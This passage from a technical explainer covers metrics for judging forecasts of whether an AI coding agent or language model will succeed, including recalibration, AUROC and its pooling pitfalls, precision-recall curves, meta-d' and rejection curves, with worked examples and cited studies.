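| Logistic | 0.60 | 0.989 | 0.0339 | 0 |
| Isotonic | 0.60 | 0.989 | 0.0339 | 0 |

Logistic and isotonic recalibration both turn C into B, so C's log loss also falls to B's 0.122. Temperature scaling achieves almost all of this improvement, though it can't change a forecast of 0.50 because the log-odds are zero.

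Even 100 earlier tasks would give about nine tenths of the improvement in the Brier score, but log loss is more sensitive to small samples. With 90 earlier tasks at a forecast of 0.80, there is a 37% chance that none failed. Isotonic regression would then turn 0.80 into 1, and one later failure would make the log loss infinite. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group prevents this.

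More flexible methods usually need more data. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) corrected the confidence scores of a model called Laya using 1,065 items, fitting and testing each correction on separate items. Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE from 0.143 to 0.073, while isotonic regression, which is more flexible, lowered it only to 0.108. The values changed under five binning rules, but temperature scaling always had the lowest ECE and the uncorrected scores the highest. Recomputing ECE under several binning rules is a quick check on any published comparison.

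The earlier tasks must be separate from the test tasks, because fitting a curve to the test outcomes can bring ECE close to zero for any predictor. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts with a logistic recalibration, which cut their ECE from 0.42 to 0.01 on 100 tasks. Even a predictor that always forecast the model's true success rate, 35%, would have an expected ECE of about 0.04 on 100 new tasks. The 0.01 is therefore probably due in part to fitting the curve on the same tasks used to measure ECE.

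Recalibration also can't supply information that the forecasts lack. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that for five of six frontier models, stated confidence didn't usefully indicate which answers were correct. The models' average confidence levels differed widely, so the number mainly indicated which model had produced it. The best correction for a model with uninformative confidence is a constant forecast, which turns it into A.

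### When calibration does not carry over

A recalibration curve records how often the target model succeeded at each forecast on earlier tasks. Applying the curve to harder tasks can make forecasts less accurate. For example, the curve changes C's forecast of 0.80 to 0.989. If the target model succeeds on only 80% of the new tasks to which C gives 0.80, the original forecast is right and the recalibrated one is about 19 percentage points too high.

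In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of loss with a language model that answers questions about future events. They trained a probe to predict whether each answer would prove right. On test questions like those used in training, the probe's ECE was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. On questions drawn from Al Jazeera, the probe's ECE roughly tripled to 0.140, still below the 0.178 for the model's stated probabilities.

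A model that is well calibrated on an easy test may be overconfident on a harder one. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several models a simple chart-reading quiz. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 97.9% and it answered 97.1% correctly, so it seemed to need no correction. On questions that required combining facts from several financial documents, its accuracy was only 83%, even when given only the relevant files. If its confidence had stayed the same, it would have been 15 points too high. A correction for one model also may not suit another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as confident as GPT-5.6 Sol on the quiz but answered only 84% correctly.

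When only a few outcomes from the new tasks are available, adjusting the old correction is safer than fitting a new curve. Adding the same amount to the log-odds of every forecast requires estimating only one number. With 100 new outcomes and a success rate of 80%, the grader could estimate the new average with a standard error of 4 percentage points, but the forecasts could still be too high or too low at particular probability levels.

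## Measuring how well forecasts separate success from failure

Recalibration can't help A, because A doesn't rank the tasks. Most papers measure ranking with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success outranks a randomly chosen failure.

### Counting pairs

The test of 1,000 tasks has 950 successes and 50 failures, which makes 950 × 50 = 47,500 pairs of one success and one failure. B earns full credit for a pair if the success has the higher forecast, half credit for a tie and nothing if the failure has the higher forecast.

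| B's forecast for the success | B's forecast for the failure | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.989 | 0.60 | 890 × 40 = 35,600 | 35,600 |
| 0.989 | 0.989 | 890 × 10 = 8,900 | 4,450 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 60 × 40 = 2,400 | 1,200 |
| 0.60 | 0.989 | 60 × 10 = 600 | 0 |

B's AUROC is 41,250 / 47,500, or 0.868. Every pair is a tie for A and D, so both score 0.50, the same as guessing. Predictor E, whose calibration errors canceled out with ten bins, scores 0.34 because it gave its higher forecast to the harder tasks.

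Ties account for nine tenths of the credit B loses. A predictor that uses only a few different probabilities will usually lose credit to ties, even if it rarely ranks a failure above a success.

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For every possible cutoff, the curve plots the share of successes with forecasts above the cutoff against the share of failures above it. The area equals the score from counting pairs. With only 50 failures, B's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03.

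### Why rescaling changes nothing

Replacing every forecast $s$ with $g(s)$, where $g$ is strictly increasing, leaves AUROC unchanged. For any success and failure, $g$ preserves which forecast is higher, or that they are tied, so the pair gets the same credit. For example, a strictly increasing function that takes 0.60 to 0.50 and 0.989 to 0.80 turns B's forecasts into C's, so C's AUROC is also 0.868.

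Temperature scaling cannot change AUROC because it is strictly increasing. The same is true of logistic recalibration if its multiplier is positive. Isotonic regression can change AUROC because it may give different forecasts the same value. It replaces both of E's forecasts with 0.95, which raises E's AUROC from 0.34 to 0.50.

As Servajean and Servajean (2026) point out in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, a model that is 100% confident in all its correct answers and 99% confident in all its wrong ones would still have a perfect AUROC.

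A simpler measure of separation, the mean forecast on successes minus the mean forecast on failures, does depend on the scale. It is 0.29 for B, 0.22 for C and only 0.01 for the model in that example. Woo and colleagues found an average gap of 0.005 across 17,420 judgments that 13 models made about their own solutions. Although a gap that small could accompany a good ranking, the gap was negative in 21 of the 52 combinations of model and dataset, meaning that the models were on average more confident when they were wrong.

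AUROC uses only the order of the forecasts, so it can get worse while the Brier score gets better. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026) describes a method that updates a probability of success as a model works through a problem. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the version that used only a numerical confidence signal had a Brier score 0.18 better than a moving average's, but its AUROC was 0.11 below that of the best simple baseline.

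### Does AUROC depend on the success rate?

People often recommend AUROC for lopsided tests because it doesn't depend on the success rate, which is true if only the mix of successes and failures changes. For example, if the grader counts each of the 50 failures ten times, the success rate falls from 95% to 66%, but every row of the table of pairs grows by a factor of ten, so B's AUROC is still 0.868.

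In practice, success rates usually change because the target model improves or the tasks get harder, and the model then fails different tasks. In the two changes below, B makes the same forecasts as before.

| | Flagged tasks that succeed | Other tasks that succeed | Success rate | B's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 60 of 100 | 890 of 900 | 95% | 0.87 |
| A new version of the agent copes with vague bug reports | 90 of 100 | 890 of 900 | 98% | 0.70 |
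| The tasks get harder in a way that B can't see | 60 of 100 | 800 of 900 | 86% | 0.61 |

AUROC falls in both cases, although the success rate rises with the new agent and falls on the harder test. The new agent avoids most of the failures that B could detect. On the harder test, B misses most of the new failures.

Studies that compare target models disagree about the direction too. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets, using the probability a model gave to its chosen letter as the forecast. Average AUROC rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.83), from 0.52 for Falcon 7B (29% accuracy) to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo (87% accuracy). Calibration error had no clear relation to accuracy. Luck probably explains part of the AUROC trend, because a model that mostly guesses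 gets some answers right by chance, which no forecast can predict.

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) found a different pattern in four small models on open-ended factual questions, where lucky guesses are rare. On one dataset, the least accurate model had the highest AUROC (0.85) and the most accurate had the lowest (0.76), but this relation disappeared on a second dataset. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) grouped mathematics problems by difficulty and found that a probe's AUROC hardly changed across the groups, although error rates ranged from 3.7% to 74.8%.

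When two predictors forecast different target models, a difference in AUROC doesn't show that one predictor is better, since one model's failures may be easier to foresee. Comparing predictors is safer when they forecast the same target model on the same tasks.

### The pooling error

Suppose a test combines 500 easy tasks, on which the target model succeeds 95% of the time, with 500 hard ones, on which it succeeds 50% of the time. A predictor forecasts 0.95 for every easy task and 0.50 for every hard one. Its AUROC is 0.78 over all 1,000 tasks but only 0.50 within each set, because all its forecasts there are tied.

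The pairs explain the difference. Of the 199,375 pairs of a success and a failure, 37% come from the same set, and the predictor gets half credit for each. The other 63% combine tasks from different sets. In 95% of those, the success is the easy task, so the predictor gets full credit. In general,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=w\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-w)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{across}}$$

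where $w$ is the share of pairs that come from the same set. Here that is 0.37 × 0.50 + 0.63 × 0.95 = 0.78.

Pooling can also give a low AUROC to a predictor that ranks the tasks in each set perfectly. For example, a target model might succeed on 90 of 100 tasks in one set and 10 of 100 in another. In the first set, the predictor gives 0.6 to every success and 0.5 to every failure. In the second, it gives 0.9 to every success and 0.8 to every failure. Its pooled AUROC is only 0.19, because it gives higher forecasts to the set where the target model usually fails.

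The problem is most severe when the target model attempts each task several times and the predictor must tell successful attempts from failed ones. Each task then acts as its own set, and almost all pairs combine attempts at different tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that fixed one Django bug in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt its bug's success rate has a pooled AUROC of 0.90 without using any information about individual attempts, but its AUROC within each bug is 0.50.

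Pooled AUROC also exceeds within-task AUROC in large datasets. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analyzed 80,036 runs of coding agents built on three Llama 3 models. Forecasting each run from the same model's failure rate on its other runs of the same task gave a pooled AUROC of 0.945. A predictor that used the first five turns of a run scored 0.69 pooled but only 0.54 within tasks. On another 67,074 runs, by the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, similar predictors scored about 0.67 pooled and stayed at chance within tasks even after twenty turns.

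Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, examined a claim that a model's internal activations show very early whether its answer will be right. His reconstruction of a probe that reads activations after four tokens reached a pooled AUROC of 0.849 on mathematics problems. When he compared only answers to the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, the probe scored 0.496, so it had mostly detected which problems were hard. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), a measure based on how strongly a model favors its top choice of token did a little better on answers to the same question, scoring 0.58, and scored 0.80 on answers to different questions. Its pooled AUROC was also 0.80, because about 99% of the pairs combined different questions.

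Recognizing hard tasks helps engineers choose which bugs to give to the agent, but it doesn't help them decide whether to stop a run that has already started. In simulations with a fixed computing budget, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that stopping unpromising runs increased the number of solved tasks only once the AUROC within tasks reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. Early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

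A grader should therefore report AUROC within each set of similar tasks, and within each task for a predictor that monitors runs. If a pooled AUROC is also useful, the grader should report it alongside the pooled AUROC of a predictor that uses only the set each task belongs to, which is 0.78 in the example of easy and hard tasks. If each task has only one attempt, attempts at the same task can't be compared, and Bulut recommends checking whether the predictor improves on a baseline that uses only the question.

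There are two common ways to average the results. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) gives every set equal weight, while Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues weight each task by its number of pairs. Equal weights keep one large set from dominating, but they also let a set with only two or three failures add a lot of noise. A set with no failures has no AUROC, so the grader should state how many sets the average leaves out.

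Scoring each attempt by the success rate of the *other* attempts at the same task always gives an AUROC of 0 within that task. Leaving out a success lowers the rate and leaving out a failure raises it, so every failed attempt gets a higher score than every successful one. Bulut points out that this result is purely arithmetic, and that 0.50 is still the right benchmark for a predictor with no information about individual attempts.

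### Precision and recall for rare failures

An AUROC of 0.868 may suggest that B's warnings are usually right, but 60 of the 100 tasks it flags succeed.

As failures become rarer, a larger share of warnings are false alarms. B flags 80% of the failures and 6.3% of the successes. If it did the same in a test of 10,000 tasks with 50 failures, its AUROC would still be 0.868, but only 40 of the 668 tasks it flagged (6%) would be failures.

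Precision and recall make this visible. With failures as the event to detect, they are

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{flagged tasks that fail}}{\text{flagged tasks}}\qquad\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{flagged tasks that fail}}{\text{all tasks that fail}}$$

In the original test, B has a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.80. If the grader raises the cutoff until B flags every task, recall rises to 1 and precision drops to 0.05. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every cutoff, and the area under it (AUPRC) summarizes the curve in one number. B's area is 0.34. For a predictor that can't tell tasks apart, the expected area equals the failure rate, so A and D get 0.05.

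That number depends slightly on how the grader connects the points. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains that the line between two points on a precision-recall curve isn't straight, because precision falls quickly at first as false alarms accumulate. The correct curve gives B 0.342. Straight lines between the points give 0.365, and average precision, a common shortcut that adds up rectangles, gives 0.33.

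The choice of event matters far more. Many software packages treat outcome 1 as the event, which here means success. The baseline is then 0.95 instead of 0.05, and B's area is 0.99. Papers that report this area for a target model that usually succeeds should also state the baseline.

Saito and Rehmsmeier argue for precision-recall curves when the event is rare. In their example, a classifier detects 60% of the events and raises a false alarm on 40% of the other cases. Its precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, is 0.60 when 10 of 20 cases are events but 0.33 when only 5 are. The ROC curve is the same in both situations, so readers may conclude from it that most warnings are correct even when most are false.

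McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the popular conclusion that the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is better than AUROC for comparing predictors when one class is much rarer than the other. They prove that correcting the order of two adjacent cases in the ranking raises AUROC by the same amount wherever they are, but raises AUPRC more when they are near the top.

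If a predictor ranks ten patches from most to least suspicious and the two bad ones come 2nd and 10th, the AUROC for detecting bad patches is 0.44 and the average precision is (1/2 + 2/10) / 2 = 0.35.

| Improvement | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Move the first bad patch from 2nd to 1st | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Move the second bad patch from 10th to 9th | 0.50 | 0.36 |

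The better measure depends on the consequences of each kind of error. McDermott and colleagues recommend the precision-recall area when false alarms are a serious problem and users will act only on the top of the list, as when engineers have time to read only a few patches. They recommend AUROC when a missed failure could cause serious harm, because the low end of the list, where the missed failures are, then matters more. They also recommend it for comparing predictors when nobody knows yet how people will use them.

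Their second objection, which matters for tests that combine several benchmarks, is that the precision-recall area tends to rise more when the ranking improves in the group where the event is more common. In one simulation with two groups, in which 5% and 1% of cases were events, they repeatedly chose the best of 15 random changes to the ranking. When they chose by the precision-recall area, the ranking got better in the first group and worse in the second. A developer who tunes a predictor this way could improve its warnings on a benchmark with many failures and worsen them on a benchmark with few.

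Many people believe that the area under the precision-recall curve should be used when events are rare. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make this claim. Of these, 167 cite no source, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make it.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Saito and Rehmsmeier are mainly concerned with what readers will conclude from a graph, while McDermott and colleagues are mainly concerned with which predictor people will choose based on a single number. For the engineers, the most useful additions to AUROC are precision and recall at the number of patches they can read. There is a similar dispute about the area under a rejection curve.

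### Separating self-knowledge from accuracy

When the target model forecasts its own success, a researcher may want to measure how well its forecasts identify its mistakes, separately from how good it is at the task. AUROC depends on both. Psychologists face the same problem when people answer a question and then rate their confidence, and they developed a correction for it.

The correction comes from signal detection theory and applies to questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. The theory assumes that each sentence produces some amount of internal evidence, which varies from sentence to sentence along a bell curve. Positive sentences have one curve and negative sentences another, both with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two means is $d'$ ("d-prime"). A researcher estimates it from the answers:

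$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it labels positive. The function $z$ converts a share into standard deviations, and $d'$ is $z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$. With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, $d'$ is about 1 − (−1) = 2.

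In this theory, an ideal observer is more confident the further the evidence lies from the dividing line between its two answers, but the AUROC of its confidence still depends on how hard the task is. An observer that favors neither answer is right 69% of the time with an AUROC of 0.66 when $d'$ is 1, and right 93% of the time with an AUROC of 0.90 when $d'$ is 3. It uses all the available evidence in both cases, so the difference in AUROC does not reflect a difference in self-knowledge.

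To correct for this, psychologists use the confidence ratings to calculate a second distance, meta-$d'$, which is the $d'$ an ideal observer would need to produce those ratings. Dividing meta-$d'$ by the actual $d'$ gives the M-ratio. A ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answers, and a lower ratio means they reflect only part of it.

Two studies from March 2026 applied these ideas to language models. Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks, each with two possible answers: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others.

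| Task | Model | $d'$ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Deleted "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

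All nine M-ratios were below 1. GPT-5's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.73 between the first two tasks, but its M-ratio barely changed, so the drop reflects a harder task more than worse self-knowledge. The two measures can rank two models differently when the models did different tasks. DeepSeek on the first task had a higher AUROC than Mistral on the second, but a lower M-ratio. When the models did the same task, the measures mostly agreed.

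Ties may also cause some of the variation in AUROC. The models used the whole confidence scale only on the first task, and a model that gives most of its answers the same rating loses credit on many pairs.

The correction depends on the assumptions that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width and that the confidence ratings are based on the same evidence as the answers, with nothing learned between answering and rating. Servajean and Servajean also note recent findings that the M-ratio isn't completely independent of accuracy or of a general tendency toward high or low confidence.

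The M-ratio requires tasks with two possible answers, which rules out most tasks people give to language models. Cacioli asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 5,000 open-ended factual questions from the TriviaQA dataset and 3,000 from Natural Questions, at seven settings of randomness, producing 224,000 answers. An earlier version of the study used the M-ratio by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two alternatives. With those alternatives, $d'$ and meta-$d'$ are both computed from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces their ratio close to 1 regardless of how well the model's confidence separates its correct answers from its errors.

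Cacioli replaced it with a measure from information theory:

$$\frac{I(\text{correctness};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correctness})}$$

This is the resolution term of log loss divided by its uncertainty term, the entropy of the outcomes. It equals the log-loss skill score a predictor would have after perfect recalibration, which is 0.38 for B and C and zero for A and D. It does not depend on normal distributions and works for any kind of question. Because small samples inflate it, Cacioli subtracted the average value obtained by randomly shuffling the confidence scores.

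| Model | Accuracy on TriviaQA | Information measure | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 48% | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56% | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58% | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 63% | 0.15 | 0.76 |

The confidence score here was the average log-probability of the words in the answer. On the information measure, the best model scored twice as high as the worst, and all four did worst on science and technology. But the measure ranked the models' confidence scores in the same order as AUROC did on both datasets.

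The information measure also doesn't correct for accuracy, which the M-ratio is meant to do. The ideal observer scores about 0.06 when $d'$ is 1 and about 0.32 when $d'$ is 3, although it uses all its evidence both times. Dividing by the entropy adjusts for how common errors are, but not for how much evidence the task provides.

Grading errors distorted earlier versions of the study, which reported that less accurate models always had more informative confidence. The automatic grader often rejected correct answers that came inside a longer sentence, missing 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After Cacioli fixed the grader, Mistral fell from first place to third, and the rank correlation between accuracy and the information measure weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and was zero on Natural Questions.

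None of these corrections would help the engineers choose between B and C. The M-ratio doesn't apply because B and C judge another system's work, and because writing a patch isn't a choice between two answers. For a target model that forecasts its own success on such tasks, a rough alternative is to compare it with other models on task sets where their success rates are similar.

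## Drawing and summarizing rejection curves

If the engineers read the patches with the lowest forecasts and merge the rest, they will want to know how many of the merged patches are good. A rejection curve shows this for every number of patches they might read. The grader draws it in four steps:

1. Sort the tasks by forecast.
2. Set aside the task with the lowest forecast, then the next lowest, and so on.
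3. After each removal, calculate the target model's accuracy on the tasks that are left.
4. Plot that accuracy against the share of tasks set aside, which is the rejection rate.

When several tasks have the same forecast, the grader can remove them in random order. The table gives the expected accuracy on the tasks that remain in the 1,000-task test. It includes E, the predictor that gave its higher forecast to the harder half of the tasks.

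| Tasks set aside | A and D | B and C | E | Perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 50 | 95% | 96.8% | 94.8% | 100% |
| 100 | 95% | 98.9% | 94.7% | 100% |
| 500 | 95% | 98.9% | 92.0% | 100% |

Setting aside the 100 tasks B flagged raises accuracy from 95% to 98.9%. B's curve is flat after that, because B gave the other 900 tasks the same forecast. A's curve is flat from the start. E's curve falls, so the engineers would do better to read patches at random than to follow E. B and C have the same curve because they rank the tasks in the same order, and the curve depends only on that order.

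Many papers plot the same information as a risk-coverage curve. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, a 2026 study on training models to abstain when they are unsure, defines coverage as the share of tasks kept and selective risk as the error rate on those tasks. At 90% coverage, B's selective risk is 1.1%.

Real curves can be much steeper than B's. *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) plots one for a small image classifier that is right about 95% of the time. Its accuracy rises to about 99.5% on the 80% of images where it is most confident.

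### Coverage at an error tolerance

Someone who can accept a certain error rate may need only one point on the curve, the largest share of tasks they can keep without exceeding that rate. A cutoff on the forecast keeps or rejects all tasks with the same forecast, so someone using B or C can keep 100%, 90% or none of the tasks, while someone using A or D can keep all or none.

| Error tolerance | A | B | C | D |
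|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The result depends on the tolerance. At 5%, the target model meets the tolerance without a predictor, so all four predictors get full scores. At 1%, B scores zero because the target model failed 10 of the 900 tasks B left unflagged, an error rate of 1.1%. The measure separates B and C from A and D only at 2%.

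A single task can also change this measure sharply. If 9 of the 900 had failed instead of 10, B's coverage at a 1% tolerance would have been 90% instead of zero. The standard error of B's 1.1% is about 0.35 percentage points, so the test is too small to tell whether the true rate is above or below 1%. The error rate at a fixed coverage is more stable, since the same change would move B's error rate at 90% coverage only from 1.1% to 1.0%. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which studies how models judge scientific claims, reports error rates at 80% and 90% coverage. A fixed coverage also suits engineers who have time to read only 100 patches.

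A cutoff chosen on the test tasks may not keep errors within the tolerance on new tasks. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) measures this problem by tuning the cutoff to each of a range of target error rates and reporting the average gap between the target and the error rate on the test set.

### Four summaries of the whole curve

Researchers who don't have a particular tolerance in mind usually summarize the curve with an area. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC) is the average accuracy over all rejection rates from 0 to 1. For B, accuracy at coverage $c$ is $0.6+0.35/c$ when $c$ is above 0.9, and 0.989 below that. The area is therefore

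$$\int_{0.9}^{1}\left(0.6+\frac{0.35}{c}\right)dc+0.9\times0.989=0.097+0.890=0.987$$

A's AUARC is 0.950, the same as the target model's accuracy. A perfect predictor keeps accuracy at 1 until coverage $c$ exceeds the success rate $p$, after which accuracy is $p/c$. Its AUARC is $p-p\ln p$, which is 0.999 here.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average error rate over all coverages, so it equals one minus AUARC when each task either succeeds or fails.

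Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed a variant, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). It divides the failures among the kept tasks by the number of all tasks instead of the number kept. At 90% coverage, B has 10 failures among 900 kept tasks, so AURC uses 10/900 and AUGRC uses 10/1,000. Multiplied by 1,000, AUGRC is the average number of bad patches the engineers would merge unread if they picked the number of patches to read at random between 0 and 1,000. That average is 25 with A, 7.5 with B and 1.25 with a perfect predictor.

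The fourth summary, the prediction rejection ratio, rescales an area so that random rejection scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 1.

| | A and D | B and C | Perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUARC (higher is better) | 0.950 | 0.987 | 0.999 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.025 | 0.0075 | 0.00125 |
| Prediction rejection ratio (higher is better) | 0 | 0.74 | 1 |

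Some papers multiply AURC or AUGRC by 100 or 1,000, so readers should check the scale before comparing values.

### The effect of the target model's accuracy

AUARC shares the raw Brier score's weakness of depending heavily on how often the target model succeeds. The table compares a constant forecast with a perfect one for two target models.

| | Constant, 60% model | Perfect, 60% model | Constant, 95% model | Perfect, 95% model |
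|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUARC | 0.600 | 0.906 | 0.950 | 0.999 |
| AUGRC | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| AURC minus the best possible AURC | 0.306 | 0 | 0.049 | 0 |
| Prediction rejection ratio | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A predictor that perfectly predicts the 60% model's failures has a lower AUARC than one that has no information about which tasks the 95% model will fail. AUGRC has the same problem by design, because Traub and colleagues want to grade the target model and the predictor as one system.

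The third row shows excess AURC, a common attempt at a correction. It gives every perfect predictor a score of zero, but a constant forecast still scores six times better for the 95% model than for the 60% model. Galil and colleagues make the same point with two models that give every answer the same confidence. The excess is about 0.18 for the model with 80% accuracy and about 0.32 for the model with 20% accuracy, though neither model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

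Differences in accuracy can affect a comparison of AUARC even when all the systems answer the same questions. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) had pairs of language models answer a question, exchange arguments and answer again. Their methods then choose a final answer and assign it a confidence. On college-level questions, one method that chooses the answer by vote had an AUARC 15 points higher than a single model's. They describe AUARC as measuring whether a system ranks its correct answers above its wrong ones. But AUARC also rises when a system gets more answers right, and these methods can change the answer, so the gain may partly reflect higher accuracy. Reporting AUROC as well would help separate the two effects.

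### How the rejection ratio relates to AUROC

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, use the prediction rejection ratio to grade uncertainty measures for translation and speech recognition systems. They assume that a person replaces every rejected answer with a correct one, so only accepted answers can contain errors. The curve plots these errors as a share of all tasks. If answers are rejected at random, this share falls in a straight line from the target model's error rate to zero as more answers are rejected.

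The areas under these curves are the AUGRC values above, so B's ratio is

$$\frac{0.025-0.0075}{0.025-0.00125}=0.737$$

This is exactly $2\times0.868-1$, where 0.868 is B's AUROC. The same relation holds for any predictor when the outcomes are success or failure. To see why, pick two tasks at random and use the second one's position in the ranking as the cutoff. The area is the probability that the first task is a failure and ranks above the second, so that nobody checks it. With success rate $p$ and failure rate $e=1-p$, this can happen in two ways. Both tasks fail, with probability $e^2$, and the first ranks higher half the time. Or the first fails and the second succeeds, with probability $ep$, and the predictor ranks them in the wrong order, with probability $1-\text{AUROC}$. Therefore

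$$\text{AUGRC}=\frac{e^2}{2}+ep\,(1-\text{AUROC})$$

Random rejection has an AUROC of one half and perfect rejection has an AUROC of 1. Putting all three areas into the ratio gives

$$\frac{ep\,(\text{AUROC}-\frac12)}{\frac12\,ep}=2\,\text{AUROC}-1$$

Someone who reports this ratio next to AUROC is therefore reporting the same result twice. E's ratio is −0.32, because its AUROC is 0.34.

Other studies use the name "prediction rejection ratio" for a different calculation. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026), which estimates uncertainty in systems of several language models, computes the ratio from AUARC. This version uses accuracy on the kept tasks, so random rejection gives a flat line instead of a falling one. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) also notes this difference. For B, the result is $(0.987-0.950)/(0.999-0.950)$, which is 0.757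 with unrounded areas. This is close to the other version's 0.737, but the two versions can have opposite signs, as an example below shows. A paper that reports a prediction rejection ratio should state which version it uses.

Unlike AUROC, the ratio can use outcomes that are a matter of degree without first dividing them into successes and failures. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) grades programs that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, and a graph can be partly right. Its curve plots the mean quality of the outputs that remain after rejection. To use AUROC, the grader would have to decide how good a graph must be to count as a success.

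With graded outcomes, though, even a perfect ranking may not help much. Malinin and Gales found that most speech transcripts were nearly perfect and a few were very bad, so rejecting those few could remove much of the error. Translation scores were spread more evenly, so even perfect rejection was only slightly better than random. Their best uncertainty measure had a ratio of 66% on a clean speech test and 46% on English-to-German translation. They suggest that part of the gap comes from the translation score, which is based on word overlap and can be low for a good translation.

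### The dispute over AUROC and AURC

The argument over which summary to use began with image classifiers. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) objected to AUROC because it can reward a classifier for making more mistakes. They trained a classifier and tested it on 10,000 images. Then they changed its 20, 100 or 300 least confident correct predictions to wrong ones, keeping the confidence scores the same.

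| Predictions made wrong | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 0.937 | 0.44% |
| 20 | 95.1% | 0.942 | 0.44% |
| 100 | 94.3% | 0.958 | 0.46% |
| 300 | 92.3% | 0.981 | 0.61% |

AUROC improves with each batch of new mistakes because the altered classifier now fails on images where its confidence was already low, which makes its failures easier to identify. But at every cutoff, it correctly classifies either the same images as the original or fewer of them. Ding and colleagues concluded that researchers should use AURC to compare systems with different accuracies.

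Galil and colleagues replied in 2023 that the experiment was artificial, because a real classifier that changed its prediction would probably change its confidence too. They evaluated 523 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and found a rank correlation of only 0.03 between AUROC and accuracy. The classifier with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy.

Galil and colleagues also gave an example in which AURC is misleading. The classifier EfficientNet-V2-XL has higher accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, but it can't reach 95% accuracy at any coverage, while ViT-B/32-SAM exceeds 95% at every coverage below 50%. ViT-B/32-SAM is therefore the better choice for anyone who needs 95% accuracy. They recommend measuring coverage at the required accuracy when that is known, and using AUROC to compare how well classifiers with different accuracies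 rank their answers.

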